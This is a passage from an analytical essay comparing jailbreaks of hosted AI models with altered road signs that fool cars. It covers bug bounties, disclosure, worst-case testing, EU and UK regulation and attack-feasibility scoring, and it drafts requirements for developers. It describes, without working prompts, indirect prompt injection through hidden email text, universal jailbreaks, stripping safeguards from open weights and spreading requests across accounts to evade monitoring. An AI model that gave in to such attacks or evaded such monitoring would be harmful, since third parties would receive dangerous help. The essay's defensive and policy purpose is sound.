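Qi and colleagues argue that safety and security describe successive stages of the same event. The attacker defeats the safeguards, which is a security failure, and the model then gives help that harms somebody, which is a safety failure. Training a model to refuse is necessary, but a determined attacker will try to get around the refusals, so the developer must also protect them against attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly separates hazards from attacks. A hazard is a category of harm, such as violent crime, and an attack is the mechanism that induces it, such as role-play or encoding. A jailbreak is then an attack that leads to a hazard, so there is no need to classify it as only one or the other.

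The joint view also helps with an old argument about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics used to point out that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making instructions were naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues accept that the danger was moderate at the time, but reply that safeguards are a critical part of the system and that their failures are worth studying before more powerful models make those failures dangerous. This reply looks stronger now because models have become far more capable since 2024.

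Their evidence that organisations neglect one side is mixed. They searched a technical report by Meta on one of its language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them about attacks on AI. A word count is a crude measure, since a developer can discuss attacks under other names. The history of medical devices is more persuasive. American manufacturers already had a general duty to manage safety risks, but this was not enough to make them consider cyber security. The Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they did, and Congress legislated on the subject in 2022.

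Safety and security can also conflict. Qi and colleagues note that training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *SoK* similarly finds that additional defences may bring only marginal gains in security while making a model slower, less useful and more inclined to refuse legitimate requests. The defences that stop the attacker in Case B may also make the model refuse to help a security researcher test her own network. Somebody has to decide how much of this harm to legitimate users is acceptable. Qi and colleagues want everyone involved to consider both perspectives. This joint view describes a jailbreak most accurately, but they do not say who should make that decision.

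### Four cases compared

A comparison of four cases shows where the definitions disagree and how far the vehicle analogy reaches.

| Case | Who intends harm? | Who suffers it? | Who can fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon | The user | Strangers | The developer |
| A third party hides instructions in material that an agent reads | The third party | Usually the user | The developer, and whoever decides what the agent may do |
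| A user asks an innocent question and gets dangerous advice | Nobody | The user, or people who rely on the user | The developer |
| Case A: someone alters a speed-limit sign that a car reads | Possibly the person who altered it | The driver and other road users | The manufacturer, and the highway authority for that one sign |

Dangerous advice to an innocent user is a safety hazard on any definition. The disputed case is a user who wants a weapon, which is a security threat if classified by its cause but a safety failure if classified by its victim. Case B has the same pattern with a different kind of harm.

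Indirect prompt injection resembles the altered sign much more closely than a jailbreak does, because with both the injection and the sign, an outsider deceives a system that is working for someone innocent. In the example from Dziemian and colleagues' study, the marketing email with hidden text corresponds to the sign, and the user who misses a contract deadline corresponds to the driver.

The resemblance matters because many defences depend on an innocent user. A car can compare the camera's reading with its map, or display the speed limit and let the driver judge whether it is plausible. An agent can ask its user before it sends money or deletes a message. Drivers and users want these checks to work, and they will probably complain when something goes wrong. In Case B the user is the attacker, who would confirm every step and has no reason to report a failure. The victim is a stranger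 who may never learn that a model was involved. The nearest equivalent in a car is an owner who disables the speed limiter, and a sign-reading camera is not designed to guard against that owner.

Someone who writes a robustness requirement by analogy with altered signs may therefore produce a good rule for agents that read emails and web pages, but one that doesn't cover Case B at all. The boundary between the two cases is also becoming less clear. A third party can in effect jailbreak an agent by using a hidden instruction to get it to do something its safeguards forbid. According to *SoK*, an agent may give a harmless final answer while its planning, memory or use of tools remains compromised. Whoever is responsible for the problem must therefore be able to examine what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

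### Which team receives the report

Bug bounties, which reward outside researchers for reporting problems, give some idea of how the labels work in practice. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams both examine reports and may pass them to each other, depending on "scope and ownership". The scheme covers third-party prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI periodically runs private schemes for jailbreaks that lead to particular harms.

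Google (2023) made a similar choice earlier, offering rewards for injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing, but not for jailbreaks that affect only "your own session". The company replaced this scheme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google now calls jailbreaks and prompt injections "content-related issues" and excludes both, but still pays for reports of attacks that modify a victim's account or data. The rewards depend on what happened to the victim rather than on the technique, which avoids some arguments about how to label an attack.

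Both companies are readier to pay for reports of attacks on their users than for reports of attacks by their users on other people. This does not show that they neglect jailbreaks, since Google asks people to report them through its products, and a public reward for every rude answer would attract many trivial reports. But a researcher who finds a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks could face the same difficulty as the test engineer with the altered sign, because the finding may be neither a security vulnerability nor within the scope of the safety scheme. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to "user harm" and have a clear remedy, but in Case B the person harmed is not the user.

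### Whether to publish a finding

Safety engineers generally want to publish failures, because an accident at one company could happen at another. Security engineers usually withhold the details until the developer has fixed the problem, because publication would help attackers. Qi and colleagues report that in nuclear cooperation, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, since information about security could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Chinese and Russian each have one word for both safety and security, so negotiators had to define carefully what they were discussing. An international agreement on "AI safety" could run into the same problem.

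When a jailbreak could cause severe harm, current practice follows the security tradition. OpenAI runs a private scheme that pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards, and it has raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The research organisation FAR.AI takes a more public approach. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) publishes results comparing how well developers' models resisted 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided jailbreaks. It also includes a section on responsible disclosure, the security profession's term for warning the affected company before the public.

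Keeping the text of a working jailbreak secret protects potential victims, at least for a while, but hiding that the jailbreak exists mainly protects the developer, because customers and regulators cannot judge a product whose failures they never hear about. Other developers also need to know, because the same attack may work on their models. Williams-King and colleagues cite attacks that worked on many different models. A sensible rule would require the developer to tell other developers privately and to publish the kind of failure without the jailbreak's text.

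### What counts as evidence

Safety evidence usually concerns the average case. Let x₁ to xₙ be requests of the kind that users ordinarily make, and let h(x) be 1 if the model gives harmful help in response to x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is then

(h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)) / n.

Security evidence concerns the worst case. The attacker rewrites each request by some method a, so that the model receives a(x) instead of x, and can choose whichever method works best. The relevant figure is the highest failure rate that any available method can produce:

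maxₐ (h(a(x₁)) + h(a(x₂)) + … + h(a(xₙ))) / n.

The average success rate across jailbreak methods can be far lower than the success rate of the best one. Suppose testers try 50 methods, and 49 never work but one works on 80% of harmful requests. The average is 1.6%, but an attacker who discovers the working method will use only that one, so 80% is the figure that matters for security. The testers may also have missed a 51st method that works even better. For this reason, Qi and colleagues describe security results as more binary, in that a single successful attack can discredit a defence.

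*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* measures both. Its safety evaluation gives the model a harmful request in its original form, and its jailbreak evaluation gives the model the same request after an adversarial technique has transformed it. A developer that reports only the safety result shows how the model treats people who ask plainly, but provides very little evidence about Case B. The safety result is still useful because many people do ask plainly, and Qi and colleagues warn against dismissing safeguards that reduce ordinary harm just because an expert can defeat them.

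A threshold can also reflect the assumptions behind a label. OpenAI accepts a report of third-party injection only if the attack works at least half the time. This is reasonable for a bounty, because engineers need a failure they can reproduce. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people's agents could expect to hijack about 100.

### Who is liable

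Liability for AI is unsettled, particularly in the United States, and Qi and colleagues compare two cases only cautiously. If a company had no safeguards and its model caused harm, a court could find the company liable. If the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately broke through its safeguards, the court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks, so there was no established standard for it to violate.

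The security label tends to favour the developer in court because it directs attention to the attacker, while the safety label directs it to the product. Under either label, a written robustness requirement would weaken the developer's argument that standards were missing. It could also help a careful developer show that it had met a definite standard.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU covers both ideas in separate paragraphs of the same article. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That paragraph lists adversarial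 examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the AI Act as dividing robustness from cybersecurity by intent, with unintentional causes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use the words differently, since what they call adversarial robustness falls mostly under the Act's cybersecurity paragraph. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and 2020 White Paper treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, and the Commission first moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the AI Act. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both intentional and unintentional threats, which could cause confusion because a certificate under that law can count as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity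 part of the AI Act's Article 15.

Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit better under cybersecurity than under robustness. The choice has legal consequences because a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, which suggests a slightly lower standard for attacks. Paragraph 4, on robustness, also requires organisational measures such as internal procedures, while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, includes only technical ones. A provider who classifies a failure as an attack may therefore have somewhat weaker obligations.

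Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard is lower because a provider has less control over outsiders' attacks than over the system's own errors. This explanation makes sense for an altered sign, since a car maker cannot stop people from tampering with road signs. It is less convincing for a jailbreak of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can see requests, limit access and close accounts. If anyone can download the model, the developer loses those powers and the explanation is more plausible.

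The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply to Case B. It describes someone who alters a sign or hides text in an email, but the user in Case B is a customer with a valid account, and so is a party to the contract. The developer could reply that its terms of use never authorised this kind of use, and a court might well accept that. But the wording, like that of the vehicle rules, seems to assume an outside attacker.

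Article 15 will not settle Case B soon in any event. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the duties for high-risk systems now apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models, discussed in "Choosing between auditing the developer and testing the product".

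### The renaming of the UK institute

On 14 February 2025 the British Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the new name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

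Case B is clearly within this remit. But "security" here refers to national security and crime, which are kinds of harm, whereas Lin and colleagues use the word for a kind of cause. The difference is clear in a written statement Kyle made ten days later (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Under an intent-based definition, a model that causes harm without any attacker is the central example of a safety problem.

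Reactions to the renaming mostly concerned what the institute might drop. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts agreed AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacking and poisoned training data. It listed jailbreaks among the concerns of people who define safety broadly, so experts and the government still used the terms differently after the renaming. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against rigid definitions that dismiss something as just a bias or content problem. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, saw the institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI, which it considers risky in themselves.

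Other institutions separate safety from security differently. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, uses "security" for controls against theft of a model's weights, and puts refusal training and filters under "deployment". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government cited national security when it restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, apparently because of a reported jailbreak. ("Keeping the requirement in force after release" covers that episode.) A requirement that simply assigned jailbreaks to "security" would therefore become the responsibility of different people in different organisations.

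### An owner for Case B

It is better to assign responsibility for jailbreaks according to what the owner can do. An owner who can only repair filters will keep doing so even when the right response is to restrict an ability to vetted customers or remove it from the model. An owner who can only retrain the model will be too slow when a universal jailbreak is spreading. The owner therefore needs authority over all the safeguards. The owner should also answer for both the state of the safeguards and the harm to outsiders, because only then does the same person have to weigh a stronger defence against the legitimate requests it would block. Whichever department the owner works in, security specialists should supply most of the testing methods, because attackers adapt. Prompt injection can have a different owner, who can rely on the user's help.

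The second line of the draft requirement is:

> *The developer shall name one owner for jailbreaks, with authority over the model's training, classifiers, access limits and monitoring. The owner shall answer both for failures of these safeguards and for the harm that such failures cause to people outside the company, and shall not close a report on the ground that it concerns safety, security or content.*

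## Describing the attacker a system must withstand

The owner of jailbreaks in Case B has authority over the safeguards but still needs to know which attackers the safeguards must stop. If a requirement names no attacker, a developer can claim to meet it by imagining a weak one, and a critic can say that nobody meets it because someone with enough time will always get through. An attacker model settles this by specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Vehicle engineers have a published method that covers much of this and scores each attack. It works tolerably when the attacker puts stickers on a road sign, but much less well when the attacker types requests into a model from another country.

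### The attack-potential method

ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, lets engineers choose how to rate the feasibility of an attack and offers three example methods in an annex. The most detailed one rates "attack potential" and comes from an older standard for evaluating IT security. Engineers give the attack points on five factors. More points mean a harder attack, so a high total means low feasibility. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the standard's example values:

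| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning the access the attacker needs | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
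| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Engineers combine this rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. ("Rating the harm a successful attack can do" covers severity.) If several routes lead to the same harm, the standard's example uses the rating of the easiest one, so a manufacturer can't lower the rating by blocking only the harder routes.

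The other two methods are simpler. One looks only at where the attacker is, and rates an attack over a network as high, from an adjacent position as medium, through local access as low and through physical access as very low. The other multiplies four values from a common scoring system for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where V stands for the attacker's position, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user must do something. Breier and Hou show that E cannot exceed 0.91 for a physical attack, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore rate every physical attack on a car as very low, however badly the manufacturer has built it. The position-only method would likewise rate every jailbreak of an online model as high, however good its safeguards. The altered sign hardly fits either method, since the attacker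 touches neither the car nor a network.

Engineers have to consider the attacker's motive separately, because it is not one of the five factors. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe how EVITA, an earlier vehicle-security project, listed motives including harming the driver, gaining a reputation as a hacker, making money, getting through traffic faster and terrorism. The motive determines what counts as success. An attacker who manipulates speed limits to get a driver fined needs a limit that is too high, while one who wants to hold up the cars behind needs a limit that is too low.

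### Scoring the two cases

The scores below apply the standard's points to both cases. The levels are illustrative judgements. "First attacker" means someone who has to develop the attack, and "copier" means someone who repeats it after publication.

| Factor | Case A, first attacker | Case A, copier | Case B, first attacker | Case B, copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
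| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High | High | High |

The first attacker in Case A is an expert who spends up to a month designing signs and needs a car of the right model to test them on, which counts as specialised equipment. The sign stands on a public road, so access is easy. The first attacker in Case B is an expert who finds a jailbreak within a day using an ordinary computer and an account.

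A small change in assumptions can change the Case A rating. If the expert needs five weeks instead of four, the score for elapsed time rises from 4 points to 17, the total becomes 28, and feasibility drops from medium to very low. EVITA's version of the scale gives only 10 points for up to six months, which would make the total 21 and the feasibility low. Breier and Hou found the same problem when they scored four attacks on the hardware of car computers. One attack used an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a security check, and it received each of the four possible feasibility ratings, depending on who carried it out and whether someone had already published the method.

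Breier and Hou therefore propose rating an attack for the copier unless evidence shows that each new target requires fresh work. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so instructions have plenty of time to spread. Breier and Hou also give a component no credit for resistance that nobody has demonstrated, and they treat a secret design as public unless the attacker needs the secret. They warn that deceiving sensors needs its own interpretation of feasibility, so their rules apply to Case A only by analogy. In particular, the copier's single point in Case A assumes that a published pattern will work on whichever car drives past.

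Researchers who tried to score camera attacks had to change the method. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security in self-driving cars that shares its short title with the jailbreak survey, drops elapsed time and replaces the window of opportunity with the distance from which the attack works. It adds 11 points to an attack's score if the attacker needs full knowledge of the system. Mainly for that reason, it rates a sticker attack published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019 as low feasibility. Without those 11 points, the attack would score no more than 13, which counts as high feasibility. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether stickers designed for a known system also work on an unknown one, which an experiment can test.

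### Factors that fit a remote attacker badly

The shortest step on the scale for elapsed time is one day, which is far too coarse for jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that his team broke one model in about 10 minutes but needed over seven hours for another released six months later. ("Designing an adversarial test and its pass mark" covers such measurements.) Although that is a large improvement, both times score 0. The scale also jumps after one month. If multiple experts needed a month to break a model, the attack would score 12 and still count as highly feasible. One more day would raise the score to 25 and drop the feasibility rating to very low.

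The window of opportunity fits even worse. For a car, it describes how long and under what conditions an attacker can reach the target. For an online model, it is practically always open, so every attacker would score 0 and the factor wouldn't distinguish between them. The camera *SoK* gives "remote" attacks on a car the full 10 points because an attacker must first break into the car's software to alter images inside it, whereas a remote attack on a chatbot would score 0.

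Vehicle engineers are also unhappy with this factor. Breier and Hou cite industry authors who found that analysts understand it very differently. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that feasibility ratings usually rest on subjective expert opinion, and they propose estimating the window by simulation. Their case study models a Bluetooth attack by one attacker on one target on British motorways. AI developers might be able to do something similar by measuring how long abusive accounts stay open.

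Scoring equipment and knowledge reveals little about Case B either, because the attacker needs only a web browser and no inside information. The remaining factors are expertise and time, and someone who copies an attack needs neither. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, observe that car companies commonly use a method called HEAVENS, which does not score time. When they estimated elapsed time from the other four factors, the two methods agreed on 189 of 256 possible combinations. This may be good enough for a car part, but for a hosted model it would discard the one factor that has visibly changed as safeguards improved.

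The method also omits how many attempts the attacker can make, what the attacker learns from each failure, and how likely the defender is to notice, all of which matter a great deal for jailbreaks. A developer who copied the vehicle scale faithfully could rate every jailbreak as highly feasible and learn nothing about which safeguards to improve.

### Sign attacks on commercial cars

For Case A, it was unclear whether attacks developed on academic models work on cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and agreed with the manufacturers not to name them. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, so there were five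 functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including one by Eykholt and colleagues and the 2019 sticker attack by Zhao and colleagues. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. They designed each attack against two publicly available detectors, then tried the printed patterns on the cars, whose software they could not inspect. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five functions, driving each one three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

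Only two of the 30 combinations worked, each on all three runs. They hid the stop sign from the car that could read both types of sign. No attack hid a speed-limit sign from any car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of the same attacks on unfamiliar academic models.

Success on academic models also did not predict which attacks would work on cars. The attack with the highest success rate on those models, 89.8%, failed on every car. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had the lowest, 18.9%, but fooled one car every time. The other attack that worked was Zhao and colleagues' sticker attack, which the camera survey had rated as having low feasibility. An attacker without inside knowledge could therefore carry it out, though only against one function of one car. A single feasibility rating for "stickers on signs" would have been wrong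 either for most of these cars or for the one that was fooled.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. They ran each combination only three times, although earlier tests on commercial cars had used a single run. They also did not try to turn one sign into another, as happens in Case A. The study by Morgulis and colleagues remains the better evidence on that, although it used an older car and hand-picked signs.

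### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds, but Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its position. They call this spatial memorization. To test it, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

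A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a real sign only once on the way towards it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. An attacker who wants the car to accept a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the car has m chances to recognise the sign, and f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates at each chance, then

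chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

chance of a false sign appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

This example uses invented numbers and treats camera frames as independent. The hiding attack works in 90% of frames, and the car accepts the false sign in only 10%.

| Frames | Real sign stays hidden throughout | False sign appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
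| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

After 20 frames, the attack that looked nine times better does far worse than the other. Real frames are not independent, because a pattern that works at one distance will probably still work a metre closer. This makes hiding easier and false signs less certain than the table indicates, but the direction of the effect is the same.

Wang and colleagues then applied this reasoning to printed attacks on academic models, using groups of frames instead of single frames. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would have detected the sign. Against such a car, its estimated success rate was 6.6%. For attacks on unfamiliar models, the average success rate across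 all three methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is much closer to the result on real cars.

Memory probably explains part of the poor result on commercial cars, but it cannot explain all of it. The car without this memory resisted every attack, and the one function that failed belonged to a car that had it. The slow driving may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues calculate the number of chances as

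m = d / (v × t),

where d is the distance from which the car can read the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise what it reads. If d is 40 metres and t is one second, a car has about 18 chances at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would then hide the sign on 15% of slow approaches and 73% of faster ones. The car-park test may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

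A later study supports the prediction about false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that people see as logos or graffiti but sign-reading software sees as a traffic sign. They report a 97% success rate on two commercial systems from leading brands. They used different patterns from the earlier study, so memory may not be the only reason for the difference. Their attacker does not need to touch a road sign, because the pattern can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

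A requirement that manufacturers withstand "altered signs" would not cover this attack, which looks like the most effective one at present. A better requirement would describe the attacker's goal, such as making the car display a wrong speed limit, and leave the means open. In Case A, the effect of memory is unclear. Wang and colleagues point out that if an altered sign reads as 30 from far away and 100 from close up, the outcome depends on whether the car keeps the first reading or the last.

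### The attacker at the roadside and the attacker at a keyboard

| | Case A: altering a sign | Case B: jailbreaking a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Presence at the scene | Necessary, at least once | Unnecessary |
| Number of tries | Few, each with a car and a printed sign | Many, and a program can make them |
| Feedback | One dashboard reading per drive | A full answer within seconds |
| Copying | Someone must put up each copy | Anyone can paste the text |
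| Anonymity | No account, but witnesses and cameras | An account, perhaps under a false name |
| What the defender can see | Usually nothing at the time | Every request and every answer |

Someone who attacks a road sign has to go to the roadside and also risks the attack being noticed. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that stickers have to be put up in advance and stay in view for a long time, so other road users may notice them. Projectors and lasers leave no trace, but they cost more and depend on the light. Someone jailbreaking an AI model doesn't have to hide the attack from passers-by.

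Sign attackers get far fewer tries than jailbreakers. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for 42 runs, or roughly three minutes per run, while the contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study made hundreds of thousands of attempts. The sign attacker also learns little from each run. The three speed-limit readers that Wang and colleagues tested displayed a new limit only as the car passed the sign, so a whole approach produced one reading. A jailbreaker sees what the model refused and how it worded the refusal, and can change the request immediately.

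A jailbreaker who can try many times, like the person with the false sign, has to succeed only once. If each new attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a working jailbreak, 1,000 attempts will find at least one about 63% of the time. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts are therefore not enough unless something also limits the number of attempts, so an attacker model for Case B has to state how many attempts the attacker can make.

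The description also has to state the attacker's goal, because safeguards are stronger against some goals than others. Davies found that the same model could be much harder to jailbreak for a narrow group of biological requests than for other harmful requests, because developers had invested in protecting that group. Evidence that a model withstands people who want help with pathogens does not show that it withstands the attacker in Case B, who wants help with a cyberattack.

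### Where the AI developer is better placed

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, close accounts and change the safeguards for every user at once. A car maker, by contrast, does not know who is tampering with a road sign and has to update the software in every affected car.

Logging matters most because, as Davies notes, the harmful processes that universal jailbreaks serve require many interactions with the model. The attacker needs to succeed only once to find the jailbreak, but has to avoid detection every time they use it. If monitoring flags each harmful request with a probability of only 10%, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 is about 88%, for the same reason that a car with memory usually catches a hidden sign. A monitor that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it loses this advantage.

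False alarms also accumulate for innocent customers. If monitoring wrongly flags one legitimate request in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 requests has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The developer would lose many honest users if it closed every flagged account, so it needs to have someone examine the flags or act only after several. An attacker can also spread 20 requests over 20 accounts so that none looks suspicious. The attacker model should therefore include the number of accounts the attacker can open, which the developer can influence by checking who its customers are.

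Changes a developer makes for all users work mainly against people who copy published attacks. Once the developer learns of a published jailbreak and blocks it, copiers have to find a new attack themselves or give up. People who attack road signs can keep copying known attacks for as long as old cars remain on the road. The powers to block jailbreaks and close accounts are useful only if the developer uses them, and closing an account does not take back help the model has already given. Davies also expects attackers to develop more sophisticated methods as defences improve, so a description of the attacker will go out of date.

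### Downloadable weights

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can run such a model on a private computer, where the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The developer can publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

An attacker who downloads a model's weights can also remove most of its safeguards. The attacker can leave out the separate classifiers. Refusals are built into the weights, but the attacker can train the model further until it stops refusing. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can manipulate, because they can remove any guardrails. Even an attacker who leaves the weights alone can calculate exactly how each change to a request affects the answer, and can try as often as the computer allows. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would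 be in the same position.

The attack-potential method barely distinguishes between hosted and open-weight models. A jailbreak of a hosted model scores between 0 and 6 in Case B, so an attack on an open-weight model can hardly score lower, and both attacks count as highly feasible. But the developer of a hosted model can still respond to an attack, while the developer of an open-weight model has to make its important decisions before release, such as whether to leave dangerous material out of the training data and whether to publish the weights at all.

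Developers of closed models might also ask why they should protect a hosted model if an attacker can download an open-weight one that never refuses. Breier and Hou make a precise version of this argument for cars. They say one attack route "dominates" another if it is no harder on any of the five factors and can cause at least the same damage. For example, an attacker who wants a speed-limit sign to disappear can unscrew it, which takes less skill than designing a sticker and misleads the driver as well as the camera. As long as the dominant route remains open, blocking the other does not reduce the risk.

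Breier and Hou stress that the argument holds only if the consequences are the same. If the hosted model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any model an attacker can download, a jailbreak gives the attacker extra help and the safeguards still matter. A developer who relies on the argument should have to show that the downloadable model helps as much with the particular harm, and check again whenever either model changes. The argument also doesn't excuse the developer who released the downloadable model.

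### An attacker for Case B

Case B needs at least two attackers: an expert who looks for a new universal jailbreak, and a person without special skills who copies one. Safeguards may stop the second and fail against the first, and a developer who reports a single result for both conceals the difference. The requirement should also prevent a developer from taking credit for powers that it does not have over the attacker in question. The third line of the draft requirement is:

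> *The developer shall describe the attackers whom the safeguards must withstand, stating each attacker's goal, skill, knowledge, number of accounts, number of attempts and feedback. They shall include an expert who searches for a universal jailbreak that gives help with cyberattacks, and an unskilled person who copies a published one. The developer may rely on logging, account closure and central changes only against attackers who have to use its servers. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer shall assume that attackers have removed every safeguard they are able to remove.*

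## Rating the harm a successful attack can do

Once a developer knows which attackers to expect, it has to judge how much harm each could do before deciding what to fix first. Car engineers grade harm mainly by injury. The harm rating matters even more for jailbreaks of hosted models, because the vehicle method rates practically all of these jailbreaks as highly feasible, and only the harm rating can separate the dangerous ones from the trivial ones.

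### Injury classes and risk values

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, has four injury classes. S0 means no injury, S1 light or moderate injuries, and S2 severe injuries that people will probably survive. S3 covers injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive. Engineers also rate how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (exposure, E0 to E4) and whether the driver or someone else can still prevent the harm (controllability, C0 to C3).

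A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorous the engineering must be. Leaving aside the zero classes, the table works like a sum:

S + E + C = 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Suppose a software fault makes a car misread the speed limit as 100 in a 30 zone, where a crash could kill a pedestrian (S3) and cars drive every day (E4). If the car only displays the limit and almost any driver would notice the error, controllability is C1, and the total of 8 gives level B. If the car sets its own speed and the driver is unlikely to react in time, controllability is C3 and the level is D. Exposure is a sensible factor for faults, but it means little in Case A because whoever alters a sign can choose a busy road.

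ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, uses attack feasibility instead of exposure and covers more kinds of harm. Engineers rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories. The ratings for Case A below are illustrative.

| Category | What engineers rate | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Injury, using the classes S0 to S3 | Severe if the car speeds up near pedestrians |
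| Financial | Loss, up to one from which the road user may never recover | Moderate, such as a speeding fine |
| Operational | Loss of vehicle functions | Moderate, since one assistance function gives wrong results |
| Privacy | Exposure of sensitive personal data | Negligible |

Each category keeps its own rating, so nobody has to decide how many leaked addresses equal a broken leg. Companies may design their own way of converting impact and feasibility into a risk value, and the standard's annex offers this example:

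| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
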